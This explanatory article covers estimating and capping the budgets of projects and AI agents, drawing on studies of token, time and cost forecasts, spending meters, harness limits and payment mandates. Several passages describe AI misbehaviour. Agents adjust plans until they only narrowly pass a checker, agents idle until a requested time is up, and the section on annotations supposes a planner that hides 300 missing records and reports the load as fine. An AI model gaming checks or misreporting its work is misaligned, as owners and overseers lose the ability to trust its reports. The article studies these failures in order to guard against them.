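Reference class forecasting turns the external approach into a procedure. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the original version, and *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how Flyvbjerg simplified it by comparing predicted with actual costs in a large sample of projects. For the shop's move, it might work like this:

1. **Choose a class of similar past projects.** The owner finds records of ten database moves at other small shops.
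2. **Compare each result with its estimate.** Dividing the actual time by the estimated time gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5.
3. **Choose an acceptable risk of overrunning.** The owner accepts a 20% risk and therefore needs the 80th percentile, the value that 80% of past projects didn't exceed. Here it is 1.6.
4. **Multiply the new estimate by that value.** The budget becomes 40 × 1.6 = 64 minutes.

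An owner who accepted a 50% risk of overrunning would budget 50 minutes, and one who accepted only 10% would budget 80. The owner doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, because the past ratios already include the delays from accented letters, server restarts and other causes in those ten moves.

Kahneman and Tversky's version keeps more of the planner's own judgement. It moves the first estimate towards the class average by an amount that depends on how predictable such projects are:

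corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (first estimate − class average),

where ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If there are no records from which to calculate ρ, the planner can estimate how often they would correctly pick the longer of two jobs. For a share p of correct answers, 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for ρ. Suppose similar moves took 90 minutes on average and the planner would be right 80% of the time. Then ρ is about 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 90 + 0.6 × (40 − 90) = 60 minutes.

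The main objection is that the budget can depend on which class the owner chooses. Suppose four of the ten moves, with ratios of 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5, involved shops that stayed open during the move. Using only these four, the owner would need a budget of 80 minutes to cover three of them. Using the other six, the owner would need 48 minutes to cover five. Kahneman and Tversky recognised that a broad class has more data but may include projects that are too different, while a narrow one may contain too few cases to show the range of outcomes. A promoter who wants approval could also pick whichever class gives the lowest budget. Choosing the class before looking at the results would make that harder.

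Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg cites the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use reference class forecasting alongside traditional methods, though its endorsement doesn't show that the method works. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method in 2016 on data from real projects, and it predicted both cost and time better than the common alternatives they tried. Such tests measure a forecast's accuracy but can't show whether a larger budget leads people to spend more, which would make the forecast look right at the customer's expense.

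### When the tools change

Past projects are a good guide only while people work in much the same way. Programmers who start using AI tools have to estimate how much the tools will change the time their work takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested how accurate these estimates are.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task.

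| Who estimated | Estimated change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| **Measured result** | **19% more** |

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their predicted and actual times was 0.64 on tasks where they could use AI and 0.59 on tasks where they couldn't. But they were wrong about whether AI saved time, both before and after doing the work.

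The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%). The developers also worked on large, mature projects that they knew very well, where AI probably helped less than it would have elsewhere. METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating the speedup from AI much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down.

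The slowdown itself is probably out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 and had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study, and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second.

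METR thinks the true savings were probably larger because of another selection effect: the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

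Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's judgement, which was poor in the first trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

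METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of a newer design, in which everyone works on the same task so that nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI. People had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without it. But a difference that large between two models suggests that the shop's owner should be careful with records of database moves made with an older model.

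## How accurate are the budgets that language models write?

People usually underestimate their own work. Language models also underestimate how many tokens a job will use, but newer ones usually overestimate how long it will take. Both kinds of estimate are so far off that the shop's owner should treat "40 minutes and 15 dollars" as a rough guide at best.

### Why an agent's bill is hard to foresee

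A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent normally sends it the whole conversation so far on every call, including the task, the model's earlier replies and the output of every tool. This text is called the context, and the provider charges for it as input each time. If the shop's agent opens a 20,000-token log file and then makes ten more calls, those calls use 200,000 more tokens than they would without the log.

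Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, express this as a rule for adding up the parts of a run. Suppose segment A is a series of calls that starts with a context of L<sub>A</sub> tokens. Three numbers describe it:

- n<sub>A</sub>, the number of calls
- g<sub>A</sub>, the number of tokens by which the context grows
- b<sub>A</sub>, the tokens the segment uses beyond n<sub>A</sub> × L<sub>A</sub>, which is the cost of rereading the starting context on every call

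When segment B follows segment A, the value of b for the two together is

b<sub>A</sub> + b<sub>B</sub> + n<sub>B</sub>g<sub>A</sub>.

The last term is the cost of rereading, during B, everything that A added.

For example, the shop's agent starts with 5,000 tokens of context and inspects the old database in four calls. The inspection uses 60,000 tokens and adds 20,000 to the context, so b<sub>A</sub> is 60,000 − 4 × 5,000 = 40,000. Loading the records then takes ten calls, and b<sub>B</sub> is 30,000. For the two steps together, b is 40,000 + 30,000 + 10 × 20,000 = 270,000, and the total is 14 × 5,000 + 270,000 = 340,000 tokens. If the agent had dropped the inspection's output before loading the records, the total would have been 140,000.

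Errors in the two parts of that last term multiply. If the agent expects the inspection to add 10,000 tokens and the loading to take five calls, but the actual figures are 20,000 tokens and ten calls, it will allow 50,000 tokens for rereading, a quarter of the 200,000 it needs.

The price also depends on the kinds of tokens used. Providers charge most for output and give a large discount on input they have recently processed (cached input). Suppose new input costs $3 per million tokens and cached input a tenth of that. Rereading the log ten times would then cost 6 cents instead of 60. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the bills of agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix software. Even with the discount, cached input was the largest item at every stage of the work.

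### Estimates made before the run

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. Each model attempted every task four times. In separate sessions, the agent had to predict its token use instead of fixing the problem, though it could still inspect the code and run commands. Its prompt included a worked example and instructions to divide the work into stages.

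The predictions correlated only weakly with the number of tokens the agents used. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. For input tokens, which make up most of the total, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi K2. Developers in METR's first trial predicted their working time more accurately, with correlations of about 0.6. The comparison is loose, because a correlation also depends on how much the tasks vary in size.

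All eight models usually guessed too low, especially for input. This may be because a model that lists the steps of a job doesn't count the rereading between them. The predictions could still help an owner identify the jobs most likely to be expensive, but not set a budget for any one job.

Estimating a task's cost can also be expensive. With two older Claude models, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task. It cost about a third as much as the task with Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much with GPT-5.2.

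Budgets are hard to estimate partly because the same agent uses a different number of tokens each time. Two runs of one task could differ by a factor of up to 30, but typically the run that used the most tokens, out of a model's four, used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. If four runs of the shop's move would cost between 10 and 20 dollars, no single figure can be right for all of them, so the agent should give a range.

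When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of a task by cost, the success rate rose a little from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited files. An agent that goes well over its estimate may therefore be repeating work without making progress, so its owner has good reason to check what it is doing.

Human estimates of a task's difficulty also predict token use only weakly. Experts rated how long each SWE-bench task would take a professional developer, and tasks rated as longer tended to use more tokens, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Token use varies by model too, with Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 using on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task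 than GPT-5.

### Estimates updated during the run

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can revise their budget forecasts as they work. The researchers recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then replayed each run to the same model, stopping after every turn except the last. At each stop, the model was shown how much it had used so far and had to give a range for what it still needed, or answer "impossible" if it predicted that it would not finish within the budget.

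The four test environments were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required looking things up, SWE-bench tasks, and a simulated business with a warehouse. The first three had budgets in tokens or turns, while the business had budgets in dollars, weeks and storage space.

If a run succeeded and still needed R tokens, a range from l to h scored

1 − (h − l) / R

if it contained R, with a minimum of zero. A range that missed R scored zero, and so did the answer "impossible". Suppose the shop's agent still needs 100,000 tokens:

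| Agent's answer | Contains 100,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 to 105,000 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 80,000 to 120,000 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 50,000 to 150,000 | Yes | 0 |
| 60,000 to 90,000 | No | 0 |
| Impossible | | 0 |

The third answer might be the most honest. If the rest of the move could easily take between 50,000 and 150,000 tokens, an agent that says so scores zero, though guessing a narrow range would give it some chance of a good score. The ranges' coverage is easier to interpret, and it was below 51% for every model in every environment. On SWE-bench, it ranged from 6.5% for Qwen3 235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

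All five models also underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, in all four environments. The model that was best at a task didn't always give the best estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most look-up questions correctly (76%), but its ranges contained the true value only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet 4.6.

### Estimates of money

The warehouse simulation is the best of these tests of money estimates, because the agent must predict what its own decisions will cost. The agent runs a manufacturing business for 24 weeks in 12 turns, deciding how much to produce, how much stock to hold and when to borrow. Across the three kinds of budget, the models' ranges contained the true value between 17% and 50% of the time.

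Lin and colleagues compared the middle of each range with the prediction of a simple rule, that the business will keep spending at its average rate so far. If it has spent $40,000 in the first four turns, the rule predicts $80,000 for the other eight. For money, the rule was often about as accurate as the models. The models usually did better on storage space, particularly early in the run.

For a job that spends money steadily, such as renting servers by the hour, the owner may therefore get just as good a forecast from a spreadsheet. The rule would fail for a move whose one large expense comes at the end. An agent might foresee that expense, but the experiment didn't test this case separately.

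### Recognising a failing run

An agent can save money by stopping when it has little chance of success. The models usually recognised late that they were likely to fail. In failed runs, after using 60% of the budget, they still expected success at more than 70% of the pauses, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, their warnings were worth acting on. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible":

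| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Stops in successful runs wrongly called impossible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% |

Stopping early lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are larger than such late warnings would suggest, probably because a single warning ends a run and a long run gives the model many chances to issue one. There was almost nothing to save on the look-up questions, where most runs were short.

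The percentages don't subtract the tokens used to ask the model for an estimate after every turn. The rule also doesn't account for where in the job a run stops, which matters if the shop's agent is stopped halfway through the switch.

Training improved the estimates, but mainly on the kind of task used for training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right only 25.5% of the time about whether a puzzle run would succeed. Training on examples raised this to about 90%. The share of its ranges that contained the actual value rose less, from 10.5% to 47% after further training. On warehouse costs, a trained version reached 78.5%. But models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on a different one.

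### Forecasts from past runs

A separate program can make the forecast instead, using records of earlier runs. TokenCast, the system that Ouyang and colleagues built around the rule for adding segments, does this with small statistical models trained on those records. It uses inputs such as the length of the context, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls made without progress. It never calls a language model, so its forecasts for a whole coding run take about 33 milliseconds of computing time.

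The researchers collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models and tested TokenCast on tasks it hadn't seen. They compared it with four other methods, including asking the agent itself, as Bai and colleagues had done. Before a run started, TokenCast's error was on average 2.2% larger than that of the best other method. Once the run was under way, its error was 30.4% smaller when it predicted the cost of a call in progress, and 27.8% smaller when it predicted the rest of the run after some calls had finished.

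The results for GPT-5.4 on coding tasks show how little the model's own estimate adds to a simple record of past costs:

| Forecast | Average error before the run, in tokens | Average error for the remaining tokens, during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The median of other tasks | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| GPT-5.4's own estimate | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

The method in the first row predicts the same number for every task, which is a crude form of reference class forecasting. GPT-5.4 read the task and inspected the code, yet its error was only 15% smaller than that method's before the run and 3% smaller during it. Even TokenCast's error of 144,000 tokens is large compared with the median GPT-5.4 run, which used about 245,000 or 315,000 tokens, depending on the agent software.

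Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, which may have made its own estimates worse.

They also asked the models for 90% ranges, which at the start of a run contained the true total 52.7% of the time. The software professionals whom Jørgensen and Teigen tested managed 64% on their first ten tasks. TokenCast's ranges contained the total 82.0% of the time, but they were about twice as wide as the models' ranges, averaging 752,000 tokens compared with 354,000. After some calls had finished, the models' ranges contained the total 77.0% of the time and TokenCast's 91.2%.

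Some of TokenCast's advantage came from a correction that the models' ranges didn't receive. The researchers set aside some tasks, measured how far the true totals fell outside TokenCast's first ranges, and widened all later ranges accordingly. An owner with enough records could correct an agent's ranges the same way, which would probably improve their coverage too.

TokenCast's forecasts also helped decide when to stop a run. In a replay of 288 coding runs by GPT-5.4, stopping based on the forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and the same share of runs finished. The replay didn't measure whether those runs had solved the problem.

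But TokenCast needs records from similar work. On a new set of assistant tasks, its estimates partway through a run had 47% more error than the agents' own. After it learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% smaller. A small shop that moves its database once every few years won't have 20 such records, but a company that moves databases for many shops could collect them quickly.

### Estimates of time

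A model has even less information about its speed than about its token use. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on one machine and 20 on another, and that the context doesn't include which machine the model is running on. The model has, however, learned from its training text how long such work takes people.

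Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks, such as writing a small program or a summary. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

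Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about pairs chosen at random, whose durations often differed by a factor of two or more. On 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner, GPT-5 was right only twice. The shop's owner could probably trust an agent to pick the faster of two plans if their durations are very different, but not if they take about the same time.

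Newer models do better, at least on longer jobs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three of them how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects that can take hours. They then timed separate runs without a time limit:

| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
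| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | Factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | Factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | Factor of 3.8 |

If the shop's agent predicts 40 minutes and is wrong by a factor of 2.6, the move will take either about 15 minutes or about 1 hour 45 minutes.

The forecasts did grow roughly in proportion to the actual times. In an earlier study by the same researchers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted about an hour and a half for almost every program they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8 looked fairly accurate only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5 needed 17.5 minutes. The programs in that study were more alike than the 222 tasks in the later one, so the newer models may have improved less than they appear to have.

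Records would help more with some models than with others. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average, so dividing them by three would remove most of the bias. Fable 5.1's forecasts were only about 1.3 times too high, and most of its error came from some forecasts being too high and others too low, which no single correction can fix.

One likely reason agents underestimate their tokens but overestimate their time is that training text contains many examples of how long people take to do a job, but few of how many tokens an agent uses. Rereading cached input also adds many tokens but probably very little time. However, the studies used different models and tasks. None of the three token studies included Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may underestimate their tokens less.

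### Working for a set time

An owner can also tell the agent how long to work instead of asking it for an estimate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the same three models to work on each task for the full length of a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable 5.1 about twice as long.

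This skill is separate from forecasting, since Astra's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. The skill can also make a budget look more accurate than it was. The researchers read the records of 49 Astra runs that had ended on time, leaving out the exam questions. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then waited until the time was up. In another 24, it went back over earlier work, which may have been useful. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each of the three models scored the same with the longest time as with the shortest.

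If the owner tells the agent that the move should take 40 minutes, a run that ends after 40 minutes is poor evidence that the move needed that long. Better evidence would come from a run with no requested time, measured from the system's logs instead of the agent's recollection. When the researchers asked agents how long a finished run had taken, the answers were close as long as the record contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, Sol's answers were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and the other two models' answers by a factor of about 2.6.

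## Can a spending limit be enforced?

An agent can keep to a budget even when its estimates are off by a factor of two, if another program counts the spending and can refuse the next charge. Without such a program, a stuck agent keeps spending until somebody notices. *Agent Contracts* describes a team that ran four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the team found out when it received a bill for $47,000.

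Most losses are smaller. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overruns from 21 software projects for building agents, and the largest loss was about $2,150. Khan looked specifically for overruns, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### How a cap works

A cap that doesn't depend on the agent's estimate has four parts:

1. **A meter outside the agent** records what each call has cost.
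2. **A check before each charge** works out the most that the next call could cost, from the length of its input and the limit on its output.
3. **A reserve** sets that amount aside while the call runs. Afterwards the meter records the actual cost and releases the rest.
4. **A rule for the limit** determines what happens when the next call might not fit.

Suppose the shop's owner sets a cap of $20, the agent has spent $18.50, and the next call could cost up to $1. The meter reserves $1. The call costs 30 cents, so the meter releases the other 70 cents, leaving $1.20 to spend. If the call after that could cost $1.50, the meter blocks it.

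The reserve matters most when several agents share a budget. If two agents check the meter at the same moment and see $1.50 left, they may each make a $1 call and push the total over the cap. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore distinguishes a check, which holds no money back, from a reservation. In Khan's tests, agents that shared an unprotected counter exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, but none of 30 runs exceeded it when only one agent could use the counter at a time. For a single agent, a four-line counter was enough.

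Reserving the worst-case cost ties up money. Khan's default method set aside a mean of 6.2 times the actual cost (median 2.5), so an agent near its cap may be unable to make calls it could afford. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the reserve close to the actual cost, but adds one to two seconds to each call. Some reasoning models also produce hidden tokens that the provider charges for but the output limit doesn't cover. The meter then can't calculate a worst case, so the owner has to rely on the provider's own limit on reasoning.

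If the connection breaks during a call, the meter may never record its cost. *Agent libOS* then charges the full reserve, which protects the budget but can't undo anything the call already did.

### When stopping costs more than overspending

If the shop's agent has spent $19.50 by the time it finishes loading the records, and the switch could cost up to $1, the meter blocks the call. This prevents an overspend of at most 50 cents, but the old database is still frozen, so customers can't change their addresses, and the new database isn't in use yet. If somebody unfreezes the old database, the copy in the new one starts to go out of date.

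Ordinary computing limits don't account for such costs. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that for a running program, termination is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed".

The owner can avoid the problem by deciding in advance where the agent may stop. Before the freeze, the meter could reserve $1.50, enough either to make the switch or to unfreeze the old database. Loading would then have to stop at $18.50, and the reserve would pay for the unfreezing. The shop would have wasted $18.50, but its customers could carry on as before. The program that enforces the cap also needs permission to lift the freeze, since the agent doesn't have it.

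*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reserves part of the declared time limit for a last turn in which the agent writes down what it has done. This turn does not extend the limit. A note would tell the shop's owner that the database is frozen, but it would not help until the owner was awake to read it.

### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* puts the limits into one document with seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). For the shop, they might be:

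| Part | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I | Accepted input | The address of the old database |
| O | Required output | A new database and a report |
| S | Skills and tools the agent may use | Export, load, count |
| R | Resource limits | 400,000 tokens, $20 |
| T | Starting time and maximum duration | 60 minutes from 2 a.m. |
| Φ | Success criteria | All 48,200 records match |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract | Any limit reached, or the owner cancels |

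An agent can hand parts of its work to sub-agents, each with its own contract. The conservation rule is that their budgets may not add up to more than the parent's:

R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>k</sub> ≤ R<sub>parent</sub>.

The parent typically keeps 10% to 15% in reserve, and whatever a sub-agent doesn't use returns to a common pool.

The rule limits the budgets the parent hands out, but sub-agents can still spend more than they were given. The system can measure a call's token use only after the call returns, so it can stop the next call but not the current one. In a test with 50 research topics and three agents per topic, the budgets handed out never broke the rule. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the system stopped it. A 15% reserve on the pipeline's total of 100,000 tokens would have covered 15,000 of the 16,000 excess. Reserving enough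 tokens for the worst case before each call, as Khan does, would make such an overshoot much less likely.

The most striking result comes from 70 programming problems, on which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. The pair used an average of 3,461 tokens with a contract and 34,606 without one. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9% with the contract, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the contract combined three changes. It capped tokens at 50,000, cut the maximum number of rounds from six to three, and showed the agents their remaining budget. Average use was far below 50,000, so the token cap probably had little effect on most problems. Without a contract, a few runaway cases seem to account for much of the token use, and the limit on rounds may have been enough to stop those.

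Tight limits can also reduce accuracy. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, and 26% of its attempts ran out of time. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 86%. In another test, on 24 crisis messages, agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens than agents without them, with about the same quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

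### A maximum the owner can read before the run

Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the largest number of attempts a run can make, using only numbers declared in advance. Each step v may make m<sub>v</sub> attempts, and a separate checker decides whether an attempt succeeded. If a later step fails, the system can send work back to an earlier one, up to R times in the whole run. The total is then at most

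(R + 1) × (m<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub> + … + m<sub>n</sub>).

Suppose the shop allows two attempts at the export, three at the load and one at the switch, and lets the agent go back once. The agent can then make two passes of up to six attempts each, or 12 in total. If a meter also limits each attempt to $2, the agent can't spend more than $24. Most runs should cost far less, so $24 is more useful as a cap than as an estimate.

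The limit R has to apply to the whole run. Going back to an earlier step restores the attempts of each repeated step. If each step had its own allowance for going back, that would be restored too, and two steps could return work to each other forever.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' contract binds the harness, the software that runs the agent, whereas a contract for ordinary code binds the party that does the work. They assume nothing about the agent. The harness may not accept a step as done until the checker has passed it. The agent can't edit the checker, and its own claim to have finished has no effect.

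Still, a harness can fail to enforce a declared limit. All 69 task definitions in their catalogue declared a time limit, but the harness checked it only between attempts. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for over 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting ended it. Fixing this revealed that the limits in 65 of the definitions were too short. They allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, while a real agent typically needed 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a demonstration program that finished in under half a second.

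Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces it. The shop's owner can run a similar check by capping a trial run at $1 and seeing whether the agent stops.

### Do separate caps add up?

If three steps each have an independent 95% chance of staying within their caps, the chance that all three do is 0.95³, or about 86%. The total may still stay within the plan's budget, because steps that cost less than their caps will often offset one that costs more.

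Suppose three steps cost $4 each on average, and each step's cost is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1. Each step then has a 95% chance of staying within a cap of $5.65.

| Chance that… | Costs are independent | Costs rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| all three steps stay within their own $5.65 | 86% | 95% |
| the total stays within the three caps combined, $16.95 | 99.8% | 95% |
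| the total stays within a shared cap of $14.85 | 95% | 83% |

If the three steps' costs are independent, the owner could set a shared cap of $14.85 instead of setting aside $16.95, and still have a 95% chance of finishing within it. But if the costs rise and fall together, savings on one step won't offset overruns on another, and the chance of exceeding the cap rises from 5% to 17%.

When one step of an agent's plan takes more money or time, other steps probably do too. A long inspection of the old database makes every later call more expensive because the agent rereads the results each time, and a slow network delays both the export and the load.

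In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) tested spending limits on simulated trips, where flights, hotels and attractions share one budget and their prices rise together. Each plan had to have at least a 90% chance of staying within the traveller's limit. When the planner treated the prices as independent, 92% of its plans failed that test. When it calculated a separate 90% margin for each item and added the margins together, no plan failed, but it found plans for only 30% of requests. When it calculated one margin for the total, it found plans for 60%.

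### Plans that only look affordable

Dev and colleagues also gave the job to three language-model agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The agents had the same planning tools and 90% rule. One tool estimated a plan's chance of going over the limit from 2,000 simulated sets of prices. Across 260 requests, 15% to 30% of the plans the agents released had a more than 10% true chance of going over the money limit.

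Most of these plans missed narrowly, and the median chance of an overrun among them was 10.3%. The agents were adjusting each plan until it just passed, not planning trips far beyond the traveller's means.

Adding a checker hardly helped, because it used the same 2,000 sets of prices as the agents' tool. With 2,000 samples, chance alone typically moves a risk estimate near 10% by about 0.7 percentage points, so a plan with a true risk of 10.3% will appear to be under 10% about a third of the time. An agent that tries several plans and keeps one that passes is likely to choose one whose estimate is too low by chance, and a checker that uses the same samples will make the same error.

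The effect also occurs when a language model doesn't do the planning. Dev and colleagues' own planning system uses a language model only to read requests and explain answers, yet it produced failing plans 22% of the time when it tested them on the same sample of prices it had used to choose them. Testing each plan on fresh prices eliminated these failures, and the system still found a plan for every request that had one.

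The agents' plans failed the same fresh test much more often, because it requires some margin for error and they had almost none. Counting each failure as no plan, the agents would have given valid plans for only 32% to 41% of the requests for which one existed, down from 61% to 69%. They had no chance to revise the rejected plans, and might have fixed many of them.

Fresh samples don't help if the price model is wrong. When Dev and colleagues made prices vary 25% more than the model assumed, only 0.7% of their own system's plans still met the 90% rule. The shop's owner should therefore compare the budget with actual bills from past moves, and withhold some of those moves from the agent while it plans.

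### Signed spending mandates

Payment companies can enforce a spending limit on purchases. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a user authorise an agent to buy something later, when the user isn't there. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user signs an "open" mandate with conditions such as a price range, a list of permitted sellers, a total budget and an expiry date. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact payment. The company that holds the user's payment details uses ordinary code to compare the two mandates before it releases a means of payment, so the agent can't persuade it to ignore the conditions.

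A limit on one payment is easy to check this way, because the limit and the amount are both in the signed documents. Checking a total budget also requires a record of every earlier payment under the mandate. To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. But this rule relies on the agent, which the mandate is supposed to restrain, so the payment company should keep its own count. At least one product that checks these mandates, FARIGATE, so far records the total budget but doesn't enforce it.

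Dakota, a payment company with its own form of mandate, counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due, much as a meter reserves money for a call in progress. It also requires an overall cap before anyone can add a payee. Dakota explains that each new payee would otherwise bring a separate budget and raise the total without anyone approving the increase.

Lumar, which tracks such standards, reported in July 2026 that AP2 was in early pilots, with no verified use in production by outside companies.

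A mandate could let the shop's agent pay the hosting company up to $15 and nobody else. It wouldn't limit the agent's token bill, which the model's provider charges to the owner's account, so that bill needs its own meter. It also wouldn't switch off a server that the agent rents by the hour and leaves running. To prevent that, the server needs a shutdown time.

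## Can annotations be trusted when the planner writes them?

A payment company can hold the shop's agent to $15 even if the agent's estimate was careless or dishonest. Assumptions and expected effects are harder to enforce, so the owner often has to rely on what the agent writes. These self-written annotations can fail in three ways:

- **The planner doesn't know.** It writes "this is the test database" because it has mistaken the live one for it. The low token estimates that most models give are probably errors of this kind too.
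- **The annotation is too weak to be violated.** It is true, but it would also be true if the step had gone wrong.
- **The planner misstates what it knows.** It has noticed that 300 records are missing, for example, and reports that the load went well.

Dishonest, mistaken and useless annotations each need a different remedy. Rewarding honesty doesn't fix mistakes the planner hasn't noticed, and an honest, well-informed planner can still write a useless postcondition.

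### A postcondition that an empty table satisfies

Suppose the agent writes this postcondition for the loading step: "Every record in the new database matches a record in the export file, field by field." This strict-looking condition is true even if the loading program loads nothing, because the new database then contains no records that could fail to match. The owner needs N = E, but the postcondition only requires N ⊆ E, where N is the set of new records and E is the set of exported ones.

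One way to find weak annotations is to invent wrong outcomes and count how many of them the annotation would reject. This is a form of mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests notice. For the shop, it might look like this:

| Postcondition | Nothing loaded | 300 records missing | Postcodes in the telephone column | Every customer gets a welcome message |
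|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer table exists | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Every new record matches an exported one | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| The new database holds 48,200 records | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| The new and exported records are identical | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The last postcondition scores three out of four. It would have had a perfect score if nobody had thought of the welcome messages, so the score depends on who comes up with the list of wrong outcomes.

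### How good are model-written postconditions?

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models write postconditions from a description of what a piece of code should do. A postcondition counted as correct if a working version of the code never violated it in a large set of tests. The researchers then measured how many faulty versions of the code the correct postconditions rejected.

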